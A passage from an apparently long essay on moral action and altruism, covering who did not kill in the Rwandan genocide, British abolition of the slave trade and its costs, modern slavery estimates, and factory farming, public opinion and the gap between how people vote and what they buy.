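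Whole communities sometimes refrained from killing. Giti was the only commune under government control where Straus found no genocide. In a study by Nyseth Nzitatira, described in Science News, the death toll elsewhere ranged from 71 to 54,700 per commune. Communes with high rates of marriage and employment had the fewest killings, and she suspects people there trusted each other and had more to lose from disorder. Some of the variation, though, must reflect how many Tutsi lived in each commune.

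### The majority who did not kill

According to the court figures, more than four in five Hutu men and about 99% of Hutu women were not guilty of violence. This is the best evidence against treating the Hutu as a nation of killers. However, not all of the men faced the same choice. In Ruhengeri, in the north, Tutsi made up less than 1% of the population, so many men there had few or no Tutsi neighbours to attack or protect.

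On the same population base as the table, about 43% of Hutu men were found guilty only of property crimes, and about 40% were not found guilty of any crime. The second group includes men who hid Tutsi, stayed indoors, or joined government-ordered night patrols but never attacked anyone. It also includes killers whom the courts missed. Nobody can reliably say how many of the men in this group were brave, frightened or indifferent.

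The majority's restraint also did little to protect the victims. In Tare, the attacks lasted four days and 63% of the Tutsi died, even though about three-quarters of adult Hutu men had no known part in the killing.

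## Atlantic slavery and its abolition by Britain

The Atlantic slave trade lasted more than three and a half centuries and was legal for most of that time. Misevich, Domingues and colleagues (2017) estimate that traders forced 12.5 million Africans onto ships bound for the Americas between 1500 and 1866. Before 1820, four enslaved Africans crossed the Atlantic for every European.

Historians estimate from SlaveVoyages, a public database of about 36,000 voyages, that 12.52 million enslaved people left Africa and 10.7 million landed, so about 1.8 million, or 15%, died on the way. The average ship took on 304 people and landed 265. At that size, the whole trade would have needed about 41,000 voyages, so historians have some record of most of them.

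Many of the records have gaps. In *Estimates of the Size and Direction of Transatlantic Slave Trade*, Eltis and Lachance (2010) explain that they sometimes know how many captives a trader bought but not how many he sold, or where a ship was heading but not whether it arrived, and have to infer the rest. The totals also leave out people who died during capture or on the march to the coast, and everyone born into slavery in the Americas.

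### A normal part of life

Slavery was far older than the Atlantic trade. The historian Christopher Brown told the 80,000 Hours podcast that it was a norm in human history. The Greeks and Romans depended on it, Vikings raided for captives, and traders took people across the Sahara from the earliest records until the twentieth century. In much of Asia and the Islamic world, owners often used slaves for sex, and rulers often used them as loyal servants.

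People knew that slavery needed justifying. Aristotle claimed that some people are slaves by nature, and Roman legal tradition treated slavery as contrary to natural law but accepted by the laws of nations. From the Middle Ages, Christians and Muslims increasingly enslaved only people outside their own faith, and so outside their moral circle. In the sixteenth century the friar Bartolomé de las Casas challenged the Spanish crown's right to enslave Native Americans. But Brown knows of no organised movement to abolish slavery altogether before the eighteenth century.

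Few people in Britain owned slaves, but a great many took part in the slave trade or the sugar business. West African rulers and merchants captured people and sold them to British crews. Investors paid for the voyages, insurers covered them, and cutlers in Sheffield made goods for export to Africa. The Church of England owned two plantations on Barbados, and customs officers collected duty on the sugar. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), put the value of British West Indian sugar in 1805–06 at about 4% of Britain's national income.

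Millions of people stirred that sugar into their tea. In 1791 the pamphleteer William Fox tried to calculate their share of the harm. He reckoned that a family that used five pounds of sugar a week, and the usual proportion of rum, could prevent the enslavement or killing of one person by giving up both for 21 months. His arithmetic was crude, but he was describing the same kind of harm as in the imaginary town of 990 buyers, where each household does a little of the damage.

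Distance made slavery easier to ignore. In *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, Wyman-McCarthy (2023) describes how Europeans thought of the colonies as "beyond the line", where ordinary moral standards were looser. Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, compares slavery to eating meat, which people may know to be cruel but keep doing because everyone else does.

### Petitions and sugar

In 1787 a small group of activists in London founded a committee to abolish the slave trade. Thomas Clarkson, a recent Cambridge graduate, gathered evidence and toured the country, and William Wilberforce led the cause in Parliament. Quakers and other Dissenters (Protestants outside the Church of England) provided most of the money and organisation.

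Their main weapon was the mass petition, which Kaufmann and Pape say had never before been a major form of popular pressure in Britain.

| Campaign | Petitions | Signatures | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 102 | Probably over 60,000 | End the slave trade |
| 1791–92 | 519 | About 390,000 | End the slave trade |
| 1814 | – | 750,000 | Make other countries end it too |
| 1833 | 5,020 | Nearly 1.5 million | Free the slaves |

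The petition signatures of 1791–92 equalled almost 20% of the adult male population, but signing required very little. Brown told 80,000 Hours that a canvasser in Nottingham would have had an easy job, since opposing slavery was plainly virtuous and had no real consequences for the signer. Still, 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the trade in 1789 even though they thought abolition would reduce their exports to Africa.

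Giving up sugar was a greater sacrifice. Clarkson estimated that about 300,000 people did so in the early 1790s, roughly 3% of the population of Great Britain. Nobody counted them, and Clarkson had reason to overestimate. Some may have stopped buying sugar to save money, because its price rose after a slave revolt in the French Caribbean in 1791.

None of this had much immediate effect on the trade. According to the history site Not Even Past, the number of captives leaving Africa peaked at around 115,000 in 1792. Parliament received most of the petitions that year, and the House of Commons voted for abolition, but the House of Lords shelved the bill. Then Britain went to war with revolutionary France, and conservatives came to see all reform as dangerous. Abolition bills failed narrowly in the Commons six times between 1795 and 1805.

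Kaufmann and Pape report that the American colonies and the United States imported 771,000 slaves in the 1790s and that British ships carried about 52% of the trade, or some 40,000 people a year. At that rate, British ships carried about 600,000 people during the fifteen-year delay from 1792 to 1807. Traders from other countries would have shipped some of them anyway, but the delay between public disapproval and abolition still did enormous harm.

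### The acts of 1807 and 1833

The turning point came in 1806, when the prime minister, William Pitt, died. The coalition that replaced him included several long-standing supporters of abolition, who had come to power for unrelated reasons. They first banned the slave trade to captured French colonies, and in 1807 Parliament banned British participation altogether.

Most abolitionists expected planters to treat the people they enslaved better once they could no longer buy new captives. The planters did not, and in 1823 the movement began campaigning to free everyone enslaved under British rule. It made slow progress until the Reform Act of 1832 extended the vote to more of the middle class. Dissenters then made up about 21% of the electorate, and between 140 and 200 of the new members of Parliament had pledged to support emancipation.

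Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act in 1833. It gave slave owners £20 million in compensation, about £25 for each of the roughly 800,000 people they held, and gave those people nothing. Most abolitionists objected that nobody could legitimately own a person. But Parliament was still full of wealthy men who did not want to set a precedent for confiscating property. Kaufmann and Pape note that ministers expected to need a 4% rise in all taxes for ten years to pay the compensation.

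The act also turned most of the freed adults into "apprentices", who had to keep working for their former owners, largely unpaid, for several more years. Owners treated them no better than before. Campaigners complained that the country had paid the £20 million and slavery had continued. In March 1838, 215 of 484 members of the Commons voted to end apprenticeship at once, against the wishes of both party leaders. After another round of petitions the government gave in, and apprenticeship ended that August.

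### Revolts by the enslaved

Enslaved people fought the system long before British campaigners did. Harris, a historian of the trade, writes that captives rebelled on at least 10% of voyages. They rarely won, but traders had to hire bigger crews, which made voyages more expensive and less frequent. Some scholars estimate that this spared about 1 million people from the crossing. That is more than six times the number British patrols later freed at sea, although the patrols presumably also discouraged some voyages.

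The most successful revolt began in August 1791 in Saint-Domingue, a French colony that was then the richest in the Americas. By 1793 the rebels had forced French officials there to declare slavery abolished. Britain invaded that year, partly to stop the revolt from spreading to its own islands. It withdrew in 1798, after more than 12,000 British soldiers had died there, mostly of disease. Napoleon sent an army to take back control in 1802. That army also lost, and the colony became independent as Haiti in 1804.

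In Britain the revolt initially hurt the abolitionists, because their opponents could associate them with revolution and massacre. Over time it also helped them, because Haiti was no longer a rival producer of slave-grown sugar, and anyone who wanted to ship more captives to Jamaica had to explain why a similar revolt wouldn't happen there.

At Christmas 1831, Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon, organised a strike in Jamaica that turned into a rising of tens of thousands. Planters' militias killed hundreds of the rebels, burned Baptist and Methodist churches, and tried to court-martial two missionaries. The attacks on the churches and missionaries appalled British Dissenters, who were about to gain many votes. Thomas Buxton, the abolitionists' leader in Parliament, warned the Commons in 1832 that there would be civil war in the colonies unless Parliament ended slavery.

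The rebels therefore deserve much of the credit for emancipation. British altruism contributed, but the rebels also made slavery expensive to maintain. They were mostly trying to free themselves and their families, so their part in emancipation is not evidence of impartial altruism.

### Interest, principle and reputation

For a century after emancipation, many British historians presented it as a triumph of national virtue. The historian Eric Williams, later the first prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, attacked that account in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that profits from slavery had helped finance British industry and that industrialists turned against slavery once they no longer needed it. By then the West Indian colonies were in decline, and British manufacturers benefited more from free trade than from protecting the planters.

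Seymour Drescher answered him in *Econocide* (1977), whose title refers to Britain's destruction of a thriving part of its own economy. The figures Kaufmann and Pape cite, several of them from Drescher, are hard to reconcile with a dying industry. Just before abolition, British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar, and their share was growing. The British West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21% in 1803–07. British West Indian sugar production then fell by nearly a quarter in the 35 years after abolition, while production in rival slave economies more than tripled.

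Few historians now accept that falling profits caused abolition. Brown told 80,000 Hours that he couldn't think of any slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable. Other parts of Williams's argument have lasted better. Wyman-McCarthy says that Williams's emphasis on free-market ideas was more enduring, and Brown accepts that slavery had weakened in some colonies, such as Barbados, by the time of emancipation.

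If abolition went against Britain's economic interest, its supporters must have had other motives. In *Moral Capital* (2006), Brown argues that many of them wanted the moral standing it would bring. During the American Revolution, colonists blamed British merchants for the slave trade, and the British mocked slave owners who demanded liberty. Neither side did much about slavery, but the quarrel made opposing it a sign of virtue. After losing the war, the British were more willing to examine their own conduct. Quakers could use abolition to reinforce their religious identity, evangelicals could use it to make piety fashionable, and Thomas Clarkson hoped to make a name for himself.

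Brown doesn't think this made them insincere. He can name only one abolitionist, the Philadelphia Quaker Anthony Benezet, for whom no other purpose mattered as much. He points out that none of the abolitionists really asked enslaved people what they wanted, and nearly all expected the people they freed to go on working much as before. Many sincere opponents of slavery believed that Africans were inferior.

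Kaufmann and Pape put more weight on religion. Dissenters believed that God punished whole nations, and they saw slavery as part of the same corruption as the Anglican establishment that restricted their own rights. They saw ending slavery as a way to save England. Anyone who campaigned mainly because he feared divine punishment was partly protecting himself.

These mixed motives may have made the movement more dependable. A campaigner moved only by pity for distant strangers could easily have given up during the years of little progress after 1793, but one who was also defending his church or his country's soul had more reasons to continue. Kaufmann and Pape suggest that enough concern for foreigners to sustain a very costly policy is "virtually never available" by itself.

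### What it cost Britain

After 1807 the Royal Navy tried to stop other countries' slave ships. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that at the campaign's height, around 1850, more than 14% of the fleet was on anti-slavery patrol. British ships captured some 1,600 vessels and freed about 150,000 people. About 5,000 Britons died in the effort, mostly of disease on the West African coast.

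Kaufmann and Pape call it the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that action against slavery reduced British incomes by an average of about 1.8% a year between 1808 and 1867. To get there, they estimated eight separate losses:

| Loss | Average share of national income |
|---|---|
| Slave trading, including supplies to traders | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
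| Higher sugar prices for consumers | 0.24% |
| Lost business shipping sugar | 0.23% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05% |

The eight items add up to 1.95%, but the stated total is 1.78%. The difference equals the figure for exports to West Africa, which may have been left out to avoid counting the same trade twice.

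Actual spending on the navy, diplomacy, courts and compensation came to 0.14% of national income, less than half the share that rich countries gave in foreign aid in 2024. Even that overstates the cost to Britain, because much of the compensation went to owners living there and stayed in the country. Nearly all the rest is business that Britain might have done if it had kept buying and using slaves. Merchants who left the slave trade could put their ships and money into something else. Some economic historians, whose work VoxEU summarises, have found that slave trading was no more profitable than other business. If so, leaving it may have cost Britain much less than 0.55% of its income.

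The largest item is also open to a moral objection. A thief who stops stealing loses income, but few people would call that loss a donation. Giving up the slave trade was restraint, and however large the sacrifice, restraint differs from spending 1.8% of national income on helping strangers.

The public did knowingly pay some of the cost of abolition. Tariffs that favoured sugar from the British colonies over cheaper slave-grown sugar cost consumers at least £5 million a year between 1835 and 1846, and Parliament debated them at length. In 1846 it decided to phase the preference out. Sugar production boomed in Cuba and Brazil, and British households bought the sugar that made slave voyages profitable while British sailors were still dying in the effort to stop the ships. By the late 1840s, slave exports from West Africa had risen to more than 78,000 people a year.

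Between 1811 and 1850, traders took about 2.1 million people across the Atlantic. The 150,000 people the patrols freed equal about 7% of that number. The trade collapsed only after Brazil, by far the largest remaining buyer, began enforcing a ban in 1850. A few months earlier, British warships had burned slave ships in Brazilian harbours. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British action with ending about 80% of the trade. The more critical *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* warns against mythologising the campaign and concludes that liberal states should use force sparingly.

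Even if Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost only half of what Kaufmann and Pape estimate, it is still a remarkable case of a country accepting losses to benefit foreigners. It lasted sixty years, under governments of both parties. Kaufmann and Pape could find no other clear case on a similar scale.

### What Britain had gained

Britain had also profited from slavery for a long time before it paid anything to end it. Economists have argued ever since Williams about how large those profits were. Engelsberg Ideas' *Did slavery cause the British Industrial Revolution?* reports that Barbara Solow concluded in 1985 that colonial slavery had raised British income and encouraged industrialisation. Others replied that the profits of the slave trade were small compared with the whole economy.

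This is hard to settle from national totals, so Heblich, Redding and Voth (2023), in *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution*, compared places within Britain, using the compensation records of the 1830s to find where slave owners lived. Places that were already prosperous might have attracted slave owners, which would make slavery look more useful than it was. The researchers therefore used bad weather on the Atlantic crossing, which killed more captives and so left some investors with less slavery wealth for reasons unrelated to their home towns.

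Places with more slavery wealth had fewer people working in farming, more in manufacturing, more cotton mills and higher property values. By one model's estimate, slavery wealth raised Britain's total income by about as much as a decade of economic growth, which was slow then by modern standards, and raised local incomes in the most involved places by more than 40%. The national figure depends on the model's assumptions, while the differences between places are firmer evidence. Either way, many Britons who had never owned slaves benefited from slavery.

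### Could slavery have lasted?

The philosopher William MacAskill uses abolition as a central example in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He argues that it was not inevitable and that slavery might have survived much longer without abolitionists. In his view, Britain after the American Revolution was in a "moment of plasticity", when its values could have developed in different directions. In an interview quoted in *Reclaiming Moral Capital*, he was more cautious, calling abolition "at least arguably" contingent.

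MacAskill relies heavily on Brown, who told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were very unlikely from the standpoint of the eighteenth. Slavery was profitable, nearly every society had practised it, and no earlier movement had tried to abolish it. Brown thinks the movement was unlikely to start, but once it existed, it could keep trying for fifty years until a favourable government took power. He makes a weaker claim in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, where he denies that abolition was inevitable but adds that he isn't calling it unlikely.

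Britain was also the first country to industrialise, which would be an odd coincidence if industrialisation and abolition were unrelated. Brown doubts that slavery ended because machines could replace slaves, or because richer and better-educated people stopped tolerating it. Owners have used slaves as soldiers, household servants and even Roman bureaucrats, so slavery could probably have adapted to a modern economy, and the wealthiest nations of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to it. He finds it more plausible that democracy brought in middle-class voters who resented the planters' privileges, though the United States was a republic and kept slavery until 1865.

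Other critics think MacAskill overstates the role of persuasion in abolition. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* criticizes him for leaving out revolution, war and the buying off of slave owners, and for mentioning Haiti mostly in his endnotes. *What We Owe the Past* calls his understanding of history "strangely naive". Leaving out revolution matters because a revolt by enslaved people doesn't depend on anyone else's moral progress.

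The rebels of Saint-Domingue won emancipation in 1793, fourteen years before Britain ended even its slave trade, and Pennsylvania passed a gradual abolition law in 1780. Both cases weaken Brown's claim that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. They were not entirely separate from events in Britain, since the American and French revolutions connected them. Still, slavery was under attack in several places at once, so its survival probably didn't depend on whether Clarkson lived to campaign against it.

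Almost three centuries passed between the first Atlantic slave voyages and the first national campaign against them. It took another eighty years for Cuba, the last major buyer, to stop importing enslaved people in 1867. Some people believed throughout that slavery was wrong, but for most of that time their belief had little effect.

### Slavery today

No country now allows one person to own another. Yet *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery*, a report by the human rights group Walk Free and two UN agencies, puts the number of people in modern slavery on any given day in 2021 at 49.6 million, or about one person in 160. This was still the standard figure in late 2026. It consists of 27.6 million people in forced labour and 22 million in forced marriages, who cannot refuse or leave because of threats, violence, deception or other coercion.

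The number counts everyone held on one day, so it can't be compared directly with the 12.5 million of the Atlantic trade, which counts everyone shipped over 366 years. The law has also changed. A Jamaican planter could call on the courts and the militia to recover someone who ran away, while a trafficker today has to hide from the police.

Walk Free built the estimate mainly from household surveys, 68 on forced labour and 75 on forced marriage, and extended the results to countries without surveys. The estimate rose by 10 million in five years, but two-thirds of that increase was in forced marriage, according to Editorji (2022), and better data could explain part of the rise. Earlier figures varied even more. SBS's *Where the World's Slaves Live* reported that Walk Free's own index rose from 35.8 million in 2014 to 45.8 million in 2016. The joint estimate for 2016 was only about 40 million.

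Walk Free's founding director, Grace Forrest, calls the 2021 total conservative because it misses much child marriage and some of the worst child labour. The Standard's *269,000 Kenyans estimated to be living in modern slavery* (2026) reports a similar view from Free the Slaves, another campaign group, which points out that many victims never appear in statistics. Critics such as the legal scholar Janie Chuang instead object to applying the word "slavery" to very different kinds of exploitation. Excluding forced marriage alone would cut the total by 44%.

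## Factory farming and what people say about it

Slaughterhouses killed 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, about 11 for every person on Earth, according to *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which the advocacy research group Faunalytics compiled from United Nations data. The number grew by 1.85% in a year, about twice as fast as the human population. The great majority were chickens. Ducks came next at 4.2 billion, more than pigs, sheep and cows combined.

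These figures leave out animals that die on the farm. They also exclude the male chicks that egg hatcheries kill soon after birth, as Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* notes.

Governments record farmed fish by weight, so researchers have to estimate how many are slaughtered. Fishcount's *Numbers of farmed fish slaughtered each year* estimates 130 billion in 2022, with a range of 86 to 180 billion. The number grew ninefold between 1990 and 2019.

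About 99% of American farmed animals live on factory farms, according to *US Factory Farming Estimates* (Anthis, 2024), which bases its calculations on the national farm census. The share is 75% for cows and over 98% for pigs, turkeys and chickens. Anthis counts a farm as a factory farm if it meets the Environmental Protection Agency's definition of a concentrated animal feeding operation, which depends largely on how many animals the farm holds. Size is a reasonable proxy for crowding, but a shed of 100,000 cage-free hens would also count as a factory farm.

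The global share is less certain. *Global Farmed & Factory Farmed Animals Estimates* (Anthis and Anthis, 2019) puts it at 74% of land animals and nearly all farmed fish, but relies heavily on an older source whose methods are unclear. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* calls three-quarters a reasonable estimate for land animals, since other countries farm less intensively than the United States.

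### How the animals live and die

An egg-laying hen in a conventional American cage has about 67 square inches of floor, less than a sheet of letter paper. Many breeding pigs spend their pregnancies in crates about two feet wide, where they cannot turn around. Workers commonly castrate piglets and cut off their tails without anaesthetic, and dairy farmers usually take calves from their mothers shortly after birth.

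Most chickens raised for meat live loose in sheds, and their main problem is how fast they grow. In a 2014 study, Zuidhof and colleagues raised a 1957 breed and a 2005 breed on the same feed. At eight weeks, the older breed averaged 0.9 kilograms and the newer one 4.2. In a 2008 study, Knowles and colleagues examined 51,000 British chickens at an average age of 40 days and found that 28% walked badly and 3% could hardly walk.

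At a typical slaughterhouse, workers hang live chickens upside down by the legs, and a machine drags their heads through electrified water before another cuts their throats. The American law on humane slaughter doesn't cover poultry. Many farmed fish suffocate in air or die in iced water, and at least 70% of all farmed fish have no legal protection at slaughter.

### Can they suffer?

The evidence that mammals and birds feel pain is strong. In 2000, Danbury and colleagues offered chickens two feeds, one containing a painkiller. Lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than healthy birds did, and they ate more of it the lamer they were, which a reflex alone would not lead them to do.

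Whether fish feel pain is more disputed. In 2003 Lynne Sneddon and colleagues injected bee venom or acid into the lips of trout. The fish rocked from side to side and took almost three hours to start eating again, about twice as long as fish injected with salt water. Some of the acid-injected trout rubbed their lips on the gravel. Morphine reduced this behaviour. The neuroscientist Brian Key objects that fish lack the brain structures that produce pain in humans, though birds also lack a human-style cortex. The *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (2024), which hundreds of researchers have signed, finds strong support for consciousness in mammals and birds and a realistic possibility of it in all vertebrates.

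Factory farming looks like a large problem even on sceptical assumptions. Anthis and Anthis estimate that 31 billion farmed land animals are alive at any time, of which about 23 billion are on factory farms. Suppose the chance that they suffer is only one in ten, and that an animal's suffering matters a hundredth as much as a person's. Their treatment would then be as bad as keeping 23 million people, roughly the population of Florida, in comparable conditions, before counting fish.

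The calculation will not persuade someone who thinks that animals have no moral standing, or that small harms to many individuals can't be added together. But few people seem to think that animals feel no pain or that their pain doesn't matter, so factory farming can be judged by the standards most people profess.

### What Americans tell pollsters

*Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017* (Anthis, 2017) asked 1,094 American adults whether they agreed with a series of statements. The percentages exclude people with no opinion.

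| Statement (some shortened) | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Farmed animals have roughly the same ability to feel pain and discomfort as humans | 87% |
| I support a ban on the factory farming of animals | 49% |
| I support a ban on slaughterhouses | 47% |
| I support a ban on animal farming | 33% |
| The animal products I buy usually come from humanely treated animals | 75% |
| Eating animals is a personal choice, and nobody may tell me what to choose | 98% |

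Nearly everyone who wanted to ban slaughterhouses must also have agreed that eating meat is a personal choice. Researchers at Oklahoma State University found 47% support for a ban so implausible that they repeated the question, and they also got 47% (University of Illinois Extension, 2018). They then asked the supporters whether they had known that there would be no meat without slaughterhouses. About 27% of supporters had not, and excluding them left 34% of all respondents in favour.

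Even that estimate of support for banning slaughterhouses is probably far too high. In 2022, Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* described a ban as a proposal before Congress and gave an argument on each side. In an experiment with 700 people, 20% supported the ban, but only 8% of those who also had to explain their answer did. Because the samples were small, the 20% could be anywhere from 11% to 35%. A larger survey, of 2,698 people, found 16% in favour and 68% against.

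People are more consistent in disliking particular practices. Sentient Media reports a survey in which 84% objected to grinding up live male chicks and 76% to separating calves from their mothers at birth. It also cites a 2023 poll for the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (ASPCA) in which 75% favoured a ban on new factory farms, though such a ban would not affect the existing supply of meat. The 47% probably reflects disapproval of how the industry treats animals rather than a readiness to live without slaughterhouses.

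### What they eat and buy

In a 2023 Gallup poll, 4% of Americans called themselves vegetarian, down from 6% in 1999, and 1% called themselves vegan. Many of these people eat meat, and Rethink Priorities cites an estimate that around 1% of Americans both call themselves vegetarian and report eating no meat.

Americans ate about 167 pounds of red meat and poultry per person in 1960 and more than 220 pounds in recent years. Chicken consumption rose from 28 pounds to about 100 over the same period. Producing a given amount of meat from chickens instead of cattle requires killing far more animals, since one cow yields as much meat as more than a hundred chickens. World meat production has grown about fivefold since 1961.

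Eggs are a good test of whether shoppers will pay for better treatment of hens, because the product is otherwise almost the same. Lusk (2018), in *Consumer Beliefs, Knowledge, and Willingness-to-Pay for Sustainability-Related Poultry Production Practices*, gave over 2,000 egg buyers a series of simulated shopping choices. Half would pay no more than 30 cents extra for a dozen cage-free eggs, but a minority would pay enough to raise the average to $1.16.

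Actual sales fit that pattern. Vukina, Oh and Moschini (2025) found in *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap* that cage-free eggs made up 15% of egg sales in California in 2018, when they cost an average of $1.37 more per dozen. In an ASPCA survey (2023), 64% of Americans said they would switch supermarkets if theirs offered no humane alternatives to factory-farmed food.

### Where voters draw the line

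In November 2018 Californians voted on Proposition 12, which set minimum space requirements for hens, breeding pigs and veal calves. It also required cage-free housing for hens and banned the sale of eggs, pork and veal from farms elsewhere that didn't comply. It passed with 62.7% of the vote, according to *Proposition Summary* (2018). A Californian eats about 25 dozen eggs a year, so at the 2018 price difference the typical supporter was voting to pay about $34 more a year.

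More ambitious measures have lost:

| Vote | Proposal | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2018 | End cages for hens, set space rules for pigs and calves | 62.7% |
| Denver, 2024 | Ban the sale of most new fur | 42% |
| Switzerland, 2022 | End factory farming within 25 years | 37% |
| Denver, 2024 | Ban slaughterhouses in the city | 36% |
| Sonoma County, 2024 | Close large animal farms within three years | 15% |

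The Swiss initiative would have given cows, pigs and chickens more space and regular outdoor access, and applied the same standards to imports. The Swiss government's *Factory Farming Initiative* warned of higher food prices and breaches of trade agreements, and argued that Swiss welfare law was already among the strictest in the world. Early polls were close to even, according to FoodIngredientsFirst's *Swiss reject ban on factory farming averting price crisis, flags industry*, so a lot of the support disappeared once people heard the arguments. Support fell in roughly the same way in Rethink Priorities' surveys.

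Higher prices can't explain the Denver and Sonoma results. Denver's ban would have closed one lamb plant, and shoppers could have bought lamb from elsewhere. Denver7's *Denver's only slaughterhouse survives as voters reject Initiated Ordinance 309* reports that opponents presented the ban as an unfair attack on an employee-owned business, most of whose workers were people of colour. In Sonoma, a county proud of its dairies, opponents told KQED that local farms were organic and welfare-certified. Sonoma County's *Official Election Results* (2024) shows that voters rejected the measure by 205,985 to 36,268. NorthBay biz's *Lessons from ‘J’ school* reports that about 37,000 people had signed the petition to put it on the ballot, slightly more than voted for it.

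Money helped the opponents. The Sonoma campaign against the measure raised more than $1.7 million, according to Ag Alert's *Sonoma County farmers celebrate Measure J defeat*, and the meat industry spent millions in Denver. Peter reports in *Abolishing factory farming in Switzerland* that Swiss campaigners thought their opponents had far more resources and that their own side had too few allies among farmers. Still, advertising alone is unlikely to produce a margin of 85 to 15. Voters had good reason to doubt that closing local farms would help animals if production moved elsewhere. They also seem to have cared more about farmers and meat workers they could picture than about the animals.

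### Why people vote for eggs they don't buy

Proposition 12 won over 60% of the vote in a state where 85% of the eggs sold came from caged hens. Vukina and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Suppose a shopper would pay *v* dollars to prevent the caging that goes into one dozen eggs, cage-free eggs cost *p* dollars more, and *N* other people each buy a dozen eggs from caged hens. She buys cage-free eggs for herself if

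*v* > *p*

but she gains from a ban if

*v*(*N* + 1) > *p*

A shopper who values a dozen eggs being cage-free at one cent won't pay $1.37 more for them, but she would pay it if that got 138 people to switch, because the change would be worth $1.38 to her. Forethought's account of moral public goods rests on the same reasoning.

Across 18,837 voting precincts, Vukina and colleagues found a bigger gap between votes and purchases where cage-free eggs cost relatively more, as their model predicts. This is fairly weak support for the model, because a high price discourages people from buying cage-free eggs whatever their reasons for voting.

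An experiment with real food and money counts against the model. *Why don't we vote like we shop?* describes how Lusk and his colleagues offered people a cookie made with cage-free eggs, a cheaper one made with eggs from caged hens, a snack without animal products, or nothing. The participants then voted on whether to ban the cheaper cookie for their whole group. About 80% of those who had chosen a snack made with eggs from caged hens voted for the ban. If they were voting to change what others bought, support should have been stronger in groups of about 50 than in groups of about five, but the gap between votes and purchases was larger in the small groups.

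Another experiment gives more support to the public-good explanation. The Becker Friedman Institute, at the University of Chicago, summarises research in which people could give money to poorer participants or vote for redistribution across the whole group. They were as willing to give to one matched partner as to vote for redistribution. They were less willing to give when the money would go to a random person or be split among all the poor, especially in larger groups. Their votes did not depend on group size. Many people may hold back from giving when they feel their contribution would be too small to matter in a large total.

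The model also predicts that in a country of several million people, *N* is so large that anyone who cares even slightly about farm animals will vote to end factory farming. Yet 63% of Swiss voters voted against ending it. Either most of them did not care at all, which the polls make hard to believe, or they cared more about something the model leaves out, such as farmers' livelihoods or people's freedom to choose their own food. Lusk thinks people may simply have different preferences as citizens and as shoppers. If so, their altruism would be unreliable, because what they do for animals would depend on whether they were voting or shopping.

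### The meat paradox

People who care about animals also eat them, which psychologists call the meat paradox. People can ease the discomfort by seeing the animals as less able to think and feel.

In a 2010 experiment, Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian gave 108 people either dried beef or nuts to eat, then asked them which of 27 animals they felt obliged to show moral concern for and what they thought of a cow. The people who had eaten beef picked fewer animals and gave the cow a lower moral status. The snack was assigned at random, so a pre-existing difference between meat-lovers and everyone else is unlikely to explain the result.

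Bastian and colleagues followed this up in *Don't Mind Meat?* (2012). When 71 people rated 32 animals, the more edible they considered an animal, the less of a mind they thought it had (a correlation of −0.42). People might prefer to eat animals with simpler minds, so the researchers next used the same animals and varied their fate. They showed 66 meat eaters pictures of a cow and a sheep, describing one as living in a paddock and the other as bound for the slaughterhouse. Participants thought the animal bound for slaughter had fewer mental abilities. In a third study, people who expected to eat meat within minutes lowered their ratings of the animal's mind more than people who expected to eat fruit, and those who did so felt less bad.

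Piazza and Loughnan (2016) found that people use evidence about animal minds selectively. Learning that a tapir or an invented species was intelligent made people think better of it, but learning the same about pigs had much less effect.

These studies used small samples, mostly from Western countries, and measured opinions just after participants ate a snack or read a short text. They show that people can adjust their view of an animal to suit what they plan to do with it, but not how far meat eating depends on this. In Anthis's survey, 87% of Americans agreed that farmed animals feel pain much as humans do. People may more commonly defend eating meat by accepting that animals suffer but believing that the ones they eat did not. The 75% who said they bought humane products apparently believed this.

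### Do shoppers lack information or alternatives?

Ignorance is the most charitable explanation for what people buy, and it is partly correct. If 99% of American farm animals live on factory farms, most of the 75% must be wrong about their own purchases. Faunalytics' *Are Consumers Willing To Give Up Animal Welfare Regulations?* describes a study in which people greatly underestimated the number of animals in large confinement operations. Those with more accurate beliefs wanted a bigger saving before they would vote to lift a ban on cages.

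But clear information closes only part of the gap between how people vote and what they buy. When Lusk and his colleagues told people which cookies contained eggs from caged hens, the share voting for the ban was still 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the share buying cage-free. Meat eaters also have little incentive to find out more. Footage from inside sheds and slaughterhouses has been free online for years, and most people prefer not to watch it.

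Attempts to persuade people to eat less meat have had small effects. Mathur and colleagues (2021) combined 100 studies of appeals to animal welfare and found that people who received one were about 22% more likely to report low meat consumption or an intention to cut down. Most of these studies relied on what people said they ate or planned to eat, often soon after the appeal. Green, Smith and Mathur (2025) included only randomised trials that measured consumption at least a day after the treatment began. Across 41 such studies, with about 87,000 participants, the average effect was 0.07 standard deviations. If the number of meals with meat per week has a standard deviation of five, that is about one fewer every three weeks.

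Efforts to reduce consumption of red and processed meat had a larger effect, about 0.25 standard deviations. Someone who replaces beef with chicken may help the climate but will be responsible for many more animal deaths.

Discussing the ethics of eating meat sometimes leads people to buy less of it. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) randomly assigned university students to discuss either that topic or charitable giving. Campus dining records showed that the share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the first group and did not change in the second. That is a good result for one class, but most of the meat purchases continued.

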